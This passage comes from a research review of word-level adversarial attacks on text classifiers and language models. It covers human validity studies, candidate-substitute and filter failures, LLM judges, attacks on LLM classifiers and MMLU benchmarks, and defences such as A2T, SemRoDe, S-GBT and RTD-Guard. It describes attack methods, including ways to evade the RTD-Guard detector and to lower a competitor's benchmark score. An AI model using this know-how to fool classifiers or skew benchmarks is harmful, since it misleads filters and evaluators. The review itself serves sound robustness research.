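| "movies" to "documentaries" | yes | no | yes | no |
| "movies" to "movie" | yes | yes | no | perhaps |
| "seen" to "observed" | yes | nearly | yes | yes |
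| "dullest" to "neatest" | no | no | yes | no |

The label also depends on the rest of the text. The sentence is adapted from a longer film review in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). When TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest" in that review, readers still gave it the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest of the review was critical. They rated its naturalness 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the original. A genetic algorithm's version, with "the dullest cinema i ve always observed", also kept its negative label but scored only 1.5 for naturalness.

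### Nine attacks and 378 readers

For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 adults all four questions. They recruited 178 through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and the rest through Prolific, a paid-survey website. The texts were film and business reviews of at most 50 words from IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. Nine attacks had altered them to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

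Each participant first read five original and five altered texts, one at a time. They labelled each as positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and decided whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts, were told how many words had changed, and tried to identify those words. Finally, they compared these four texts with their originals.

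Readers gave the correct label to 88.8 percent of the originals and 71.9 percent of the altered texts. They suspected 21.4 percent of the originals and 60.3 percent of the altered texts of being computer-altered. On a scale from 1 to 4, the originals averaged 3.44 for clarity and the altered texts 2.60. The table shows the results for each attack, and its last column gives ratings, also from 1 to 4, of how well the meaning survived.

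| Attack | Correct label | Suspected | Changed words found | New grammar errors | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% | 29.0% | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% | 55.4% | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% | 16.4% | 1.70 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 34.5% | 2.67 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 47.0% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 43.9% | 2.09 |
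| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 39.1% | 1.99 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% | 48.0% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% | 50.5% | 2.47 |
| All | 71.9% | 60.3% | 52.4% | 40.6% | 2.11 |

BAE and CLARE take their substitutes from masked language models, which favour words that fit the sentence over synonyms. They introduced the fewest grammar errors, but readers were worst at identifying the original labels of their altered texts, doing little better than guessing.

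Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers misclassified 28 percent of the altered texts. Readers also misclassified 11 percent of the originals, so the attacks probably account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points. Readers found about half of the changed words, compared with the roughly 23 percent they would have found by picking words at random.

The suspicion rate is probably higher than it would be for typical attacks, because readers grew more suspicious as more words changed, and the study deliberately covered the whole range up to 40 percent of words changed. In 41 percent of the readings of altered texts, the attack had changed more than 30 percent of the words, whereas TextFooler changed an average of 16.7 percent when Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on short film reviews. The share of correct labels stayed about the same as more words changed.

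The grammar results probably contain a mistake. The paper reports that readers saw grammar errors in 38.9 percent of the altered texts, and that they were more likely to suspect texts without errors (73.0 percent) than texts with them (44.6 percent). But the questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant that the text had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting errors, readers actually suspected the ungrammatical texts more often, as one would expect, and considered only 38.9 percent of the altered texts grammatical. This mistake would also explain why CLARE's texts appeared to have the most errors when readers saw them alone but the fewest new errors when readers also saw the originals. The table's figures for new errors come from a separate question that doesn't have this problem.

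The rates don't show how many texts passed several tests at once. Since 71.9 percent of the altered texts kept their label and 39.7 percent raised no suspicion, somewhere between 12 and 40 percent did both. For the originals, the range is 67 to 79 percent.

### Suspicion on a five-point scale

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, found a much lower suspicion rate than Dyrmishi and colleagues did. They collected about 3,700 judgments of film-review sentences on a scale from 1 (certainly human, with no computer alteration) to 5 (certainly computer-altered). Three of their four attacks replaced words, and the fourth introduced typos. Readers gave a 4 or 5 to 27 percent of the altered sentences and 17 percent of the originals. For sentences altered by TextFooler, the rate was 21 percent, about a third of the rate in Dyrmishi and colleagues'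 study.

The five-point scale probably explains part of the gap, because readers could express mild doubt without calling a text altered. Tonni and colleagues point out that counting every score above 1 as suspicion raises their figure to 71 percent, closer to the earlier result. But this rule also flags 61 percent of the original texts, so it doesn't reconcile the two studies.

Readers also disagreed with one another. Three people scored each of 315 sentences, and all three agreed on only 43. Their disagreement averaged 0.61 on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1.33 (maximum disagreement), compared with about 0.70 if they had picked scores at random in the same overall proportions. A single reader's suspicion is therefore weak evidence about a particular text.

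When Tonni and colleagues told a new group that most of the sentences were altered, the share scoring 4 or 5 rose to 31 percent for altered sentences and 26 percent for originals. The warning made readers more suspicious but did not help them tell the two apart.

### How many substitutes are synonyms

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the poor quality of altered texts to the pools of candidate substitutes. PWWS, the first attack they examined, takes its candidates from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms by sense. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to speak well of something, so "commend" is a synonym. WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate" under a different sense of "recommend", but PWWS doesn't distinguish between senses when it collects candidates.

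Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news reports. They found that 20.2 percent of the replacements were synonyms for the word as used in the report, while 75.4 percent were synonyms for a different sense of the word. In one report, a scientist had analysed a politician's blood, but the altered text read "analyzed his lineage".

They then took words that TextFooler had replaced and examined the top 30 candidates from three other sources. BERT can propose substitutes by infilling, which hides the original word, or by reconstruction, which leaves it visible. The table shows the average number of candidates of each kind.

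| Kind of candidate | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, infilling | BERT, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym, wrong sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other form of the word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

Even the best source offered a true synonym for at most about one word in five. But the last row may include some good substitutes, because Chiang and Lee counted only synonyms listed in WordNet, which lists few. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) reports that WordNet supplied an average of just over three substitutes per word, and none for "pie". No source could fill 30 places with WordNet synonyms. Still, the sample outputs suggest that most of the other candidates are bad. In one, TextFooler changed the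 launch date of a "manned rocket" into the timeline of a "desolate bomb".

### Why the filters miss bad substitutes

An attack can start with a bad candidate pool and still produce good texts if its filters work. Chiang and Lee therefore tested whether the similarity of counter-fitted vectors can separate true synonyms from other candidates. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, similarity scored 0.98 at separating true synonyms from antonyms and at least 0.90 at separating them from random words, but only 0.63 at separating them from synonyms of a different sense of the word.

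The similarity measure scored 0.43 at telling synonyms from other forms of the same word, which is worse than guessing. "Recommends" and "recommendation" are usually closer to "recommend" than its synonyms are, so a stricter threshold removes the synonyms first. This helps explain why TFAdjusted, with its limit of 0.9, made changes such as "film" to "films".

Comparing whole sentences didn't help catch changes in meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in a text and measured its similarity to the original with a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into one vector. Antonyms gave almost the same similarity as synonyms. Even with random common words, the similarity mostly stayed above 0.8, and many attacks set their minimum similarity at around 0.85 or lower. Sentence encoders rarely learn to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words, because their training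 doesn't require it.

The remaining safeguard is the grammar checker. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed verbs to forms that were always wrong. On average, they changed 4.37 verbs per text, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors. A checker that looks for known patterns can catch "he go", where the subject is next to the verb. It is more likely to miss the error in "the company that two chemists founded win a grant", because catching it requires identifying "company" as the subject of "win".

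These weaknesses make each other worse. A strict limit on word similarity favours other forms of the same word, which often make the sentence ungrammatical, and the grammar checker misses many of these errors.

### People as attackers

If programs write bad adversarial texts because they don't understand language, people should write better ones. Mozes and colleagues tested this with 43 crowd workers, 170 film reviews and the classifier RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The workers could replace words but not insert or delete them. They had to keep the meaning and grammar intact and try at least 15 changes per review. A web page coloured each word by its influence score and showed the classifier's confidence after every change.

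Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of these texts and of four programs' versions of the same reviews. The table gives the drop in naturalness on a five-point scale, where a negative number means an improvement. The figures for naturalness and number of queries cover only texts that fooled the classifier and kept their sentiment.

| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Of these, kept sentiment | Drop in naturalness | Texts with more grammar errors | Queries |
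|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 34.7% | 10.9 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 37.1% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 92.4% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 56.5% | 515 |
| PSO | 100.0% | 82% | 0.17 | 22.4% | 140,956 |

People did worst at keeping the sentiment. The web page showed them immediately whether they had fooled the classifier, but not whether a reader would still agree with the label, which may have tempted them to change the text too much. Their texts were not significantly more or less natural than the programs'.

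People's one clear advantage was that they used fewer queries, but the count leaves out the queries used to calculate the influence scores, one for each word. A typical IMDB review has about 215 words, so including these queries would bring people's total close to BAE's.

Mozes and colleagues take the results as a sign that the task itself is hard. Crowd workers succeeded on 86 percent of reviews when they could ignore meaning and grammar, but on 49 percent when they couldn't. Researchers experienced in language processing did even worse under the same restrictions. Still, valid attacks were not rare in the study. The workers fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment on about 28 percent of the reviews, and TextFooler did so on about 92 percent.

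### How many attacks are valid

The strongest evidence that these attacks change a text's meaning comes from *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), which estimates that 96 to 99 percent of successful attacks on BERT fail to preserve it. Crowd workers rated whether individual word swaps, shown in a short stretch of text, preserved the meaning. Only 24 percent of TextFooler's swaps received an average rating of "somewhat agree" or higher.

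An attack usually swaps several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if every swap was acceptable. If a share q of swaps is acceptable and swaps are independent, an attack with i swaps is valid with probability qⁱ. For TextFooler, this probability is 24 percent for one swap, 6 percent for two and 1.4 percent for three. Averaged over the number of words each attack swapped, the estimated share of valid attacks was about 4 percent for TextFooler and 1 percent for BAE.

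The estimate depends on the swaps being independent. If some texts are easier to alter well than others, good swaps will cluster in those texts. In the extreme case, 24 percent of TextFooler's texts would contain only good swaps and be valid, while the rest would contain only bad ones. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is too generous, if anything, because readers are less forgiving when a sentence contains several changes.

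Much of the disagreement between studies arises because researchers ask readers different questions. Readers still gave TextFooler's altered texts the original label in 86 percent of readings in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study and for 93 percent of reviews in Mozes and colleagues' study. Jin and colleagues asked whether the altered text was similar to the original, counting "similar" as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0, and got an average of 0.91 on film reviews. When researchers ask whether every swap preserves the meaning, only about 4 percent of altered texts pass. These results are compatible because a review can contain several bad swaps and still be obviously negative.

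### Language models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers have started using language models instead. In *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked both people and GPT-4 whether altered texts had kept their meaning. The table shows attack success rates before and after removing the texts the judges rejected.

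| Attack | All successes | Accepted by people | Accepted by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |

GPT-4's totals are close to people's, but agreement on individual texts is less certain. On a five-point scale, GPT-4 gave the same score as people 72 percent of the time and came within one point 99 percent of the time, but a one-point difference can change whether a text counts as valid.

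Later studies give reasons both to trust and to doubt language models as judges of altered texts. *Q-FAKER* (2025) sets a good example by having four people judge the label, meaning and naturalness of each text separately, and it also uses ChatGPT as a judge. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) reports that GPT-4 agrees with people about the naturalness of altered program code, but part of its evidence is a Mann-Whitney test with a p-value below 0.05, which normally means that two sets of scores differ rather than agree. In *YESciEval* (2025), a small model, Llama 8B, gave overly generous scores to deliberately corrupted answers to scientific questions, and a judge that lenient would accept too many adversarial texts.

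More recent attacks often rewrite whole passages. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) covers 36 ways of altering texts to fool programs that detect AI writing. GPT-4o rated how well the altered texts preserved the meaning, and the average for each method fell between 4.0 and 4.9 out of 5. Three people judged 300 pairs of texts and found at least 92 percent fluent and faithful to the topic. Being faithful to the topic is a looser standard than keeping the same meaning, since an altered text can stay on topic and say the opposite.

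### The reply from attack designers

Designers of attacks can answer that low averages don't matter if readers accept some of the altered texts. Zang and colleagues tested PSO, their own attack, on BERT with short film reviews. Readers gave the correct label to 72 percent of the altered texts and 90 percent of the originals. On a three-point scale of naturalness, the altered texts scored 2.18 and the originals 2.30. The researchers also picked out 692 valid altered texts by hand, so such texts do exist, at least by the standard of keeping the label.

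That standard is looser than synonymy. The substitutes for "pie" included "cake", "pizza" and "cheese", which are not synonyms but would rarely change the opinion expressed in a film review.

Attackers can also search for valid texts directly. Zhou and colleagues trained a small language model to score how well an altered text kept the original meaning, and added it to four attacks. On short film reviews, the attacks succeeded 86.2 percent of the time without the model, but GPT-4 accepted the altered text for only 25.6 percent of the reviews. With the model, the attacks succeeded 52.3 percent of the time, but GPT-4 accepted the altered text for 37.8 percent of the reviews. The original attacks had evidently stopped at the first text that fooled the classifier and missed better ones.

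This gain may be smaller than it looks, because the small model was trained on GPT-4's ratings and GPT-4 also judged the results. The check also doesn't cover the other questions. One text that passed it contains the phrase "almost wasn't needed seeing" about a show.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that real attackers often don't need to hide their changes. Someone trying to get an insult past a filter, for example, only needs the victim to understand it. Tonni and colleagues answer that a fake review or a phishing email has to convince its reader as well as fool the filter.

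An attack may pose a security threat even if few of its altered texts are valid. Hauser and colleagues estimated that only 4 percent of TextFooler's outputs are valid. If each output independently has that chance, an attacker who generates 50 has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one valid text, and can find it by reading them. This suits a spammer who can choose among many fake reviews, but it helps much less when the attacker has to deliver one particular message, because 50 versions of the same text are likely to fail for the same reason.

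## How robust classifiers are now and what defences add

Researchers usually measure a classifier's robustness by its accuracy under attack, the share of test texts it still labels correctly after an attacker has tried to alter each one. Texts it mislabels before the attack count as errors here, but the attack success rate usually leaves them out, so the two figures don't add up to 100 percent. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) used TextFooler to lower a BERT news classifier's accuracy from 94.5 to 19.1 percent, a fall of 75.4 points. They reported a success rate of 79.6 percent, which must be a share of the texts BERT had labelled correctly.

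### Fresh attacks and fixed limits

Accuracy under attack is a poor measure of robustness unless the attack targets the classifier being measured. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* reports that a BERT film-review classifier, after adversarial training, correctly labelled 94 percent of the TextFooler texts that had fooled ordinary BERT. But when TextFooler attacked the retrained classifier directly, it succeeded 66 percent of the time.

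The result also depends on how much the attacker may do. Li and colleagues (not the group behind TextBugger) found that earlier tests of defences had used different substitutes, different numbers of queries and different limits on how many words could change. They therefore gave every attack the same four limits:

- The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, according to a sentence encoder.
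- Each word has at most 50 substitutes.
- The attack may change at most 30 percent of the words in a news item or 10 percent of those in a film review.
- The number of queries is at most 50 times the number of words.

This allows 13 changes and 2,200 queries for an average news item of 44 words, and 20 changes and 10,400 queries for an average film review of 208 words. The defences also had to work without access to the attacker's list of substitutes.

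In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) let their attacks run for up to 512 rounds with 256 candidates in each. They found that smaller budgets could make a model look more robust than it was.

The same attack on the same dataset can have very different success rates in different papers. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on Yelp reviews was 93.2 percent in Morris and colleagues' test but 55.9 percent in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. The second BERT model was trained on a sample of 30,000 reviews, and the attack's settings may also have differed. If one paper reports a similarly lower success rate against a defended model than another reports against an undefended one, the difference might not be due to the defence.

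Fixed limits make results comparable, but they don't guarantee that the altered texts are valid, because sentence encoders miss many changes in meaning. Accuracy under attack therefore counts some correct label changes as errors.

### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify a text if the user lists the categories in a prompt and asks for one of them. *Confidence Elicitation* tests an attack on two openly available models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The attack prompts the model for up to 20 guesses at the label, then for its confidence in each, from "highest" to "lowest". It converts these ratings to points, from 5 down to 1, and uses each label's share of the points as a rough probability.

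The attack then chooses up to five words at random and tries replacing them with neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors, keeping a swap if it lowers the model's confidence. The comparison attack, SSPAttack, uses only the model's output labels. It starts with a heavily altered text that the model already misclassifies, then tries to bring it closer to the original.

| Model | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Success rate | SSPAttack's success rate |
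|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | film-review sentences | 90.6% | 72.7% | 19.7% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | news topics | 61.6% | 43.1% | 30.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | yes-or-no questions | 60.2% | 32.7% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | film-review sentences | 87.9% | 71.8% | 17.9% | 14.1% |
| Mistral-7B | news topics | 66.0% | 40.8% | 38.3% | 20.0% |
| Mistral-7B | yes-or-no questions | 59.9% | 36.2% | 39.3% | 31.0% |

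The confidence levels a model states help the attacker. Successful attacks that used them on Llama's film-review labels took an average of 26 queries, compared with 83 for SSPAttack.

The attacks succeeded most often on tasks the models did poorly even without an attack. Both models were right on about 60 percent of the yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get about half, and their accuracy on news was about 30 points below that of a trained BERT classifier. When a model is close to guessing, it is easy to change its answer. The film-review sentences are a better test, and the models' accuracy on them fell by 16 to 18 points.

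That is far less than BERT's fall in accuracy from 86.0 to 11.5 percent when Jin and colleagues attacked it with TextFooler on short film reviews. But TextFooler ranked the words first, had no limit of five and used 166 queries per text. The attack on Llama also succeeded more often when it could change more words or choose from more substitutes, so the two results don't show that Llama is more robust than BERT.

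Some of the successful attacks also produce poor text. One changed a description of a film from "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama's label changed from positive to negative. "Serious heed at" is ungrammatical, and "blithely" could well be a criticism.

Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, attacked 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic and professional subjects. Answering these questions amounts to classification with four labels. The attacks could read the model's probabilities for the four answers and edit the question and instructions, but not the answers. The table shows each model's accuracy on the original questions and on versions that BAE had altered to fool one of the three models.

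| Model answering | Original questions | Aimed at Mistral-7B | Aimed at Qwen2-7B | Aimed at Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 47% | 51% | 53% |
| Qwen2-7B | 74% | 68% | 52% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 64% | 60% | 53% |

Each model lost 12 to 22 points on questions whose words were replaced to fool it, and 5 to 9 points on questions altered to fool another model. The attack on Qwen2 moved it from first place to second, barely ahead of Mistral. An attack that made typos instead of replacing words generally lowered scores less.

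Dubrovsky and colleagues then accepted an edit only if the other two models still answered correctly. Under this rule, an attack on Mistral lowered its accuracy to 46 percent, while Qwen2 stayed at 74 and Llama rose to 71. The other models were stable partly because the rule discards any edit that misleads them. Still, the result shows that someone could use small edits to a benchmark to make one competitor look worse.

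The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. Dubrovsky and colleagues report that Qwen2-7B's accuracy is 52 percent in one table and 69 percent in another, under what appears to be the same attack. BAE's substitutes also often change the meaning of the text, and changing one term in an exam question can change the correct answer.

These models date from 2023 and 2024 and have seven or eight billion parameters, so they are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and we can't infer from these results how those models would do. Within the range that Dubrovsky and colleagues tested, larger models were not obviously more robust. The 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 each lost 17 points under the BAE attack.

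### Cheaper adversarial training: A2T

Adversarial training needs thousands of altered texts, and ideally new ones as the classifier changes. A2T, short for "Attacking to Training", is a method from *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that makes this affordable. It trains the classifier on the original texts once, then makes three more passes through the data. Before each of these passes, it attacks the current classifier until it has enough successful texts to equal 20 percent of the training set. The classifier then learns to minimise

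loss on the original texts + loss on the altered texts

with the correct labels for both.

Attacking 1,000 film reviews with TextFooler took 17,268 seconds. Ranking words by gradient instead of deletion cut this to 8,760 seconds. A2T, which ranks words by gradient and also compares sentences with a smaller network, took 5,988 seconds. It still checks parts of speech and takes its substitutes from counter-fitted vectors.

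The table shows the success rates of five fresh attacks on BERT, before and after A2T training.

| Attack | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
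| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

A2T protects well against its own attack. Against the others, it helps considerably on IMDB but hardly at all on short film reviews, apart from a modest gain against PSO. This is probably because A2T's attack has strict constraints, so the classifier never trains on most of the substitutes that looser attacks use.

A2T training barely changes ordinary accuracy, which rose slightly on three datasets and fell by 0.13 points on SNLI. A variant that took its substitutes from BERT's predictions lowered accuracy on all four datasets, by between 0.5 and 2.4 points. Those substitutes often change a text's meaning while its label stays the same, so the classifier can learn, for example, to treat "bad" as "good". All five attacks replace words, so the results don't show whether A2T helps against insertions or deletions.

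### Bringing original and altered texts together: SemRoDe

Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) added a different kind of penalty in *SemRoDe*. Before BERT assigns a label, it represents the whole text as a vector of 768 numbers. Formento and colleagues found that the vectors of original and altered texts formed separate clusters. The classifier's final layer was trained on the vectors of original texts, so it makes mistakes when an attack moves a text's vector outside their cluster.

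They measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, the least total distance that one cloud of points must travel to become another. Word Mover's Distance applies the same idea to the words of two texts, whereas here each point is a whole text. SemRoDe trains the classifier to minimise

loss on the original texts + λ · distance between the two clouds

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The version that minimised transport distance directly was unstable and worked only with carefully chosen settings. One possible reason is that training uses small batches, and the best way to move a few dozen points may differ from the best way to move the whole dataset. Formento and colleagues therefore relied mainly on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which transforms the two sets of points and compares their averages. Minimising MMD also reduced the Wasserstein distance.

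The next table shows BERT's accuracy on short film reviews. Both versions of SemRoDe trained on texts from TextFooler. Li and colleagues' FreeLB++ perturbs word vectors during training.

| Training | No attack | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 21.2% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| TextFooler texts added | 85.6% | 21.0% | 31.6% | 11.8% | 4.0% |
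| A2T | 86.8% | 18.0% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| FreeLB++ | 84.2% | 26.6% | 32.4% | 16.4% | 3.8% |
| SemRoDe, transport distance | 85.6% | 37.4% | 35.6% | 28.6% | 13.4% |
| SemRoDe, MMD | 85.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 28.6% |

With maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), SemRoDe raised accuracy by 12 to 25 points under every attack and lowered it by only 0.2 points on unaltered text. On RoBERTa, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.0 to 54.8 percent and lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 0.8 points. It also took much less computing time than FreeLB++. Still, TextFooler succeeded on more than half the reviews that the SemRoDe-trained BERT had labelled correctly.

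A2T did no better than ordinary training here, which agrees with the weak results on short film reviews in its own paper. The evidence on FreeLB++ conflicts more clearly. Li and colleagues found that on news it beat the previous best defence by 13.6 points under TextFooler and slightly improved ordinary accuracy. In Formento and colleagues' test on film reviews, it scored only 2.6 points higher than ordinary training. Their attacks had far more freedom, since they allowed altered texts with a similarity as low as 0.5, compared with 0.84 in the news test.

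SemRoDe's penalty ignores labels, so it can miss successful attacks. Suppose positive reviews lie at +1 and an equal number of negative ones at −1, and an attack moves every review to the opposite position. Every attack has succeeded, but the original and attacked reviews are distributed identically, so the distance between them is zero. Real attacks don't swap the clusters this neatly, but Formento and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose taking labels into account in future work. Their tests, too, cover only word substitutions.

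### A guarantee for a fixed set of words: S-GBT

A classifier that survives every known attack may still fail against a better one. Certification aims to rule this out by proving that no permitted combination of substitutions can change the label. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) bases its proof on how quickly the network's outputs can change as its input changes.

Let F be one of the network's outputs and δⱼ the change in the j-th input number. Their bound is

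|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

Here Mⱼ is an upper limit on the slope of F anywhere in the permitted region, and Tⱼₖ is one on its curvature (how fast the slope changes). If the outputs can't change enough to close the gap between the correct label and the runner-up, the label is safe. During training, penalties on M and T push the network towards smaller slopes and less curvature. An earlier method, GBM, penalised only the slopes.

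The bound Bouri and colleagues printed can't be tighter than GBM's, although they present it as a tighter guarantee. If the slope never exceeds M between x and x′, the first sum alone limits the change. The second sum is never negative, so adding it can only loosen the bound.

A curvature limit is useful when combined with the actual slope at the original text. An example is moving x from 1.44 to 0.94 in F(x) = tanh(x), whose slope is at most 1 and curvature at most 0.77.

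| Calculation | Change in F |
|---|---|
| True change | 0.16 |
| Actual slope at 1.44, plus curvature term | at most 0.20 |
| Largest slope alone | at most 0.50 |
| Largest slope plus curvature term, as printed | at most 0.60 |

The curvature penalty may still make a network harder to attack in practice, and the experiments measure this. The 90.7 percent that Bouri and colleagues call "certified robust accuracy" is accuracy under the PSO attack, not the share of texts for which the bound proves that the label is safe.

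They also measured it only on texts that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, which hides the loss of ordinary accuracy. For a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten categories, S-GBT lowered that accuracy from 72.6 to 63.3 percent. Multiplying the two accuracies gives the share of all texts that the classifier gets right under attack. The table does this for PWWS. (A BiLSTM is an LSTM that processes the text in both directions.)

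| Dataset and classifier | No attack, GBM → S-GBT | Under PWWS, GBM → S-GBT | Share of all texts, GBM → S-GBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 90.2% → 79.4% | 76.3% → 80.3% | 68.8% → 63.8% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 89.6% → 88.4% | 76.8% → 86.1% | 68.8% → 76.1% |
| Yahoo, convolutional | 72.8% → 63.3% | 66.2% → 88.6% | 48.2% → 56.1% |
| Yahoo, BiLSTM | 73.0% → 66.4% | 67.0% → 88.0% | 48.9% → 58.4% |

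S-GBT's advantage on Yahoo shrinks from more than 20 points to 7.9 for the convolutional network and 9.5 for the BiLSTM. On IMDB, it becomes a disadvantage for the convolutional network.

Even this may be too favourable. Every earlier method in the comparison scores lower under attack than on ordinary texts, as expected if the scores are shares of all texts. But S-GBT scores higher under attack than on ordinary texts in ten of twelve cases. If the earlier methods' scores are shares of all texts, GBM does better than S-GBT in all twelve cases.

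The guarantee assumes that the attacker replaces each word only with one of its eight nearest neighbours, and only if that neighbour is within a distance of 0.5. The three attacks in the experiments take substitutes from WordNet, counter-fitted vectors and HowNet, so they can use words outside this set. The guarantee also doesn't cover insertions or deletions, because they shift every later word to a new position. For the BiLSTM, Bouri and colleagues compute the bound only for the last step in each direction, so a guarantee for the whole text would also have to track how changes build up over the earlier steps.

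The method also depends on the type of network. A convolutional network with ReLU, a common activation function made of straight lines, has zero curvature almost everywhere, so the new penalty has nothing to reduce.

### Looking for replaced words: RTD-Guard

A detector leaves the classifier as it is and tries to catch altered texts. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, noticed that a suitable network already existed. ELECTRA, a language model from 2020, learned by examining texts in which another model had replaced some of the words and deciding which words were original. Attackers also replace words, so Zhu and colleagues used ELECTRA without further training. Their detector works in four steps:

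1. ELECTRA estimates how likely each token is to be a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It asks the classifier for its confidence in the same label with and without the masks.
4. It flags the text if the square of the difference exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3 in confidence.

In one news item about an email scam, TextFooler-style substitutions changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier's label switched from science and technology to world news. After the detector masked most of the substituted words, the classifier assigned the original label again, with 96 percent confidence.

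Ranking tokens by gradient works less well for this purpose. In an unaltered review, the largest gradients often belong to the words that express the reviewer's opinion, and masking those words also changes the classifier's confidence. ELECTRA flags words that don't fit their context, which in ordinary text are more likely to be names or rare terms than opinion words.

Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on news, IMDB and Yelp texts that TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TFAdjusted had altered to fool BERT. The detector caught 96.3 to 100 percent of the altered texts at a setting that wrongly flagged 10 percent of the originals. It needs two queries per text and processed 2,444 news items in 35 seconds, while a detector that deletes one word at a time took 384 seconds.

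The detector doesn't change the classifier's accuracy, but it raises many false alarms. If one text in a hundred is adversarial, then out of 10,000 texts it would catch about 98 of the 100 adversarial ones and also flag 990 ordinary ones, so about ten out of eleven alarms would be false. A spam filter that blocked every flagged message would be unusable, but a person could still check the flagged messages.

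None of the attackers in these tests knew about the detector. An attacker who did could also run ELECTRA and choose only substitutes that it classifies as original. The attacker could also keep changing words after the label flips, until masking five tokens is no longer enough to shift the classifier's confidence. If the attacker deletes a word instead of replacing it, there is no replaced word to find. The detector also works only in languages that have a model like ELECTRA.

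### Training against one attack and facing another

A2T and SemRoDe gave some protection against attacks not used in their training, but those attacks were similar to the ones used and also replaced words. Tamber and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks, on models that score texts instead of classifying them. These were search systems that rank passages for a query and reward models that rate a chatbot's answers. An attack on such a model succeeds if, for example, it makes an irrelevant passage score higher than a relevant one.

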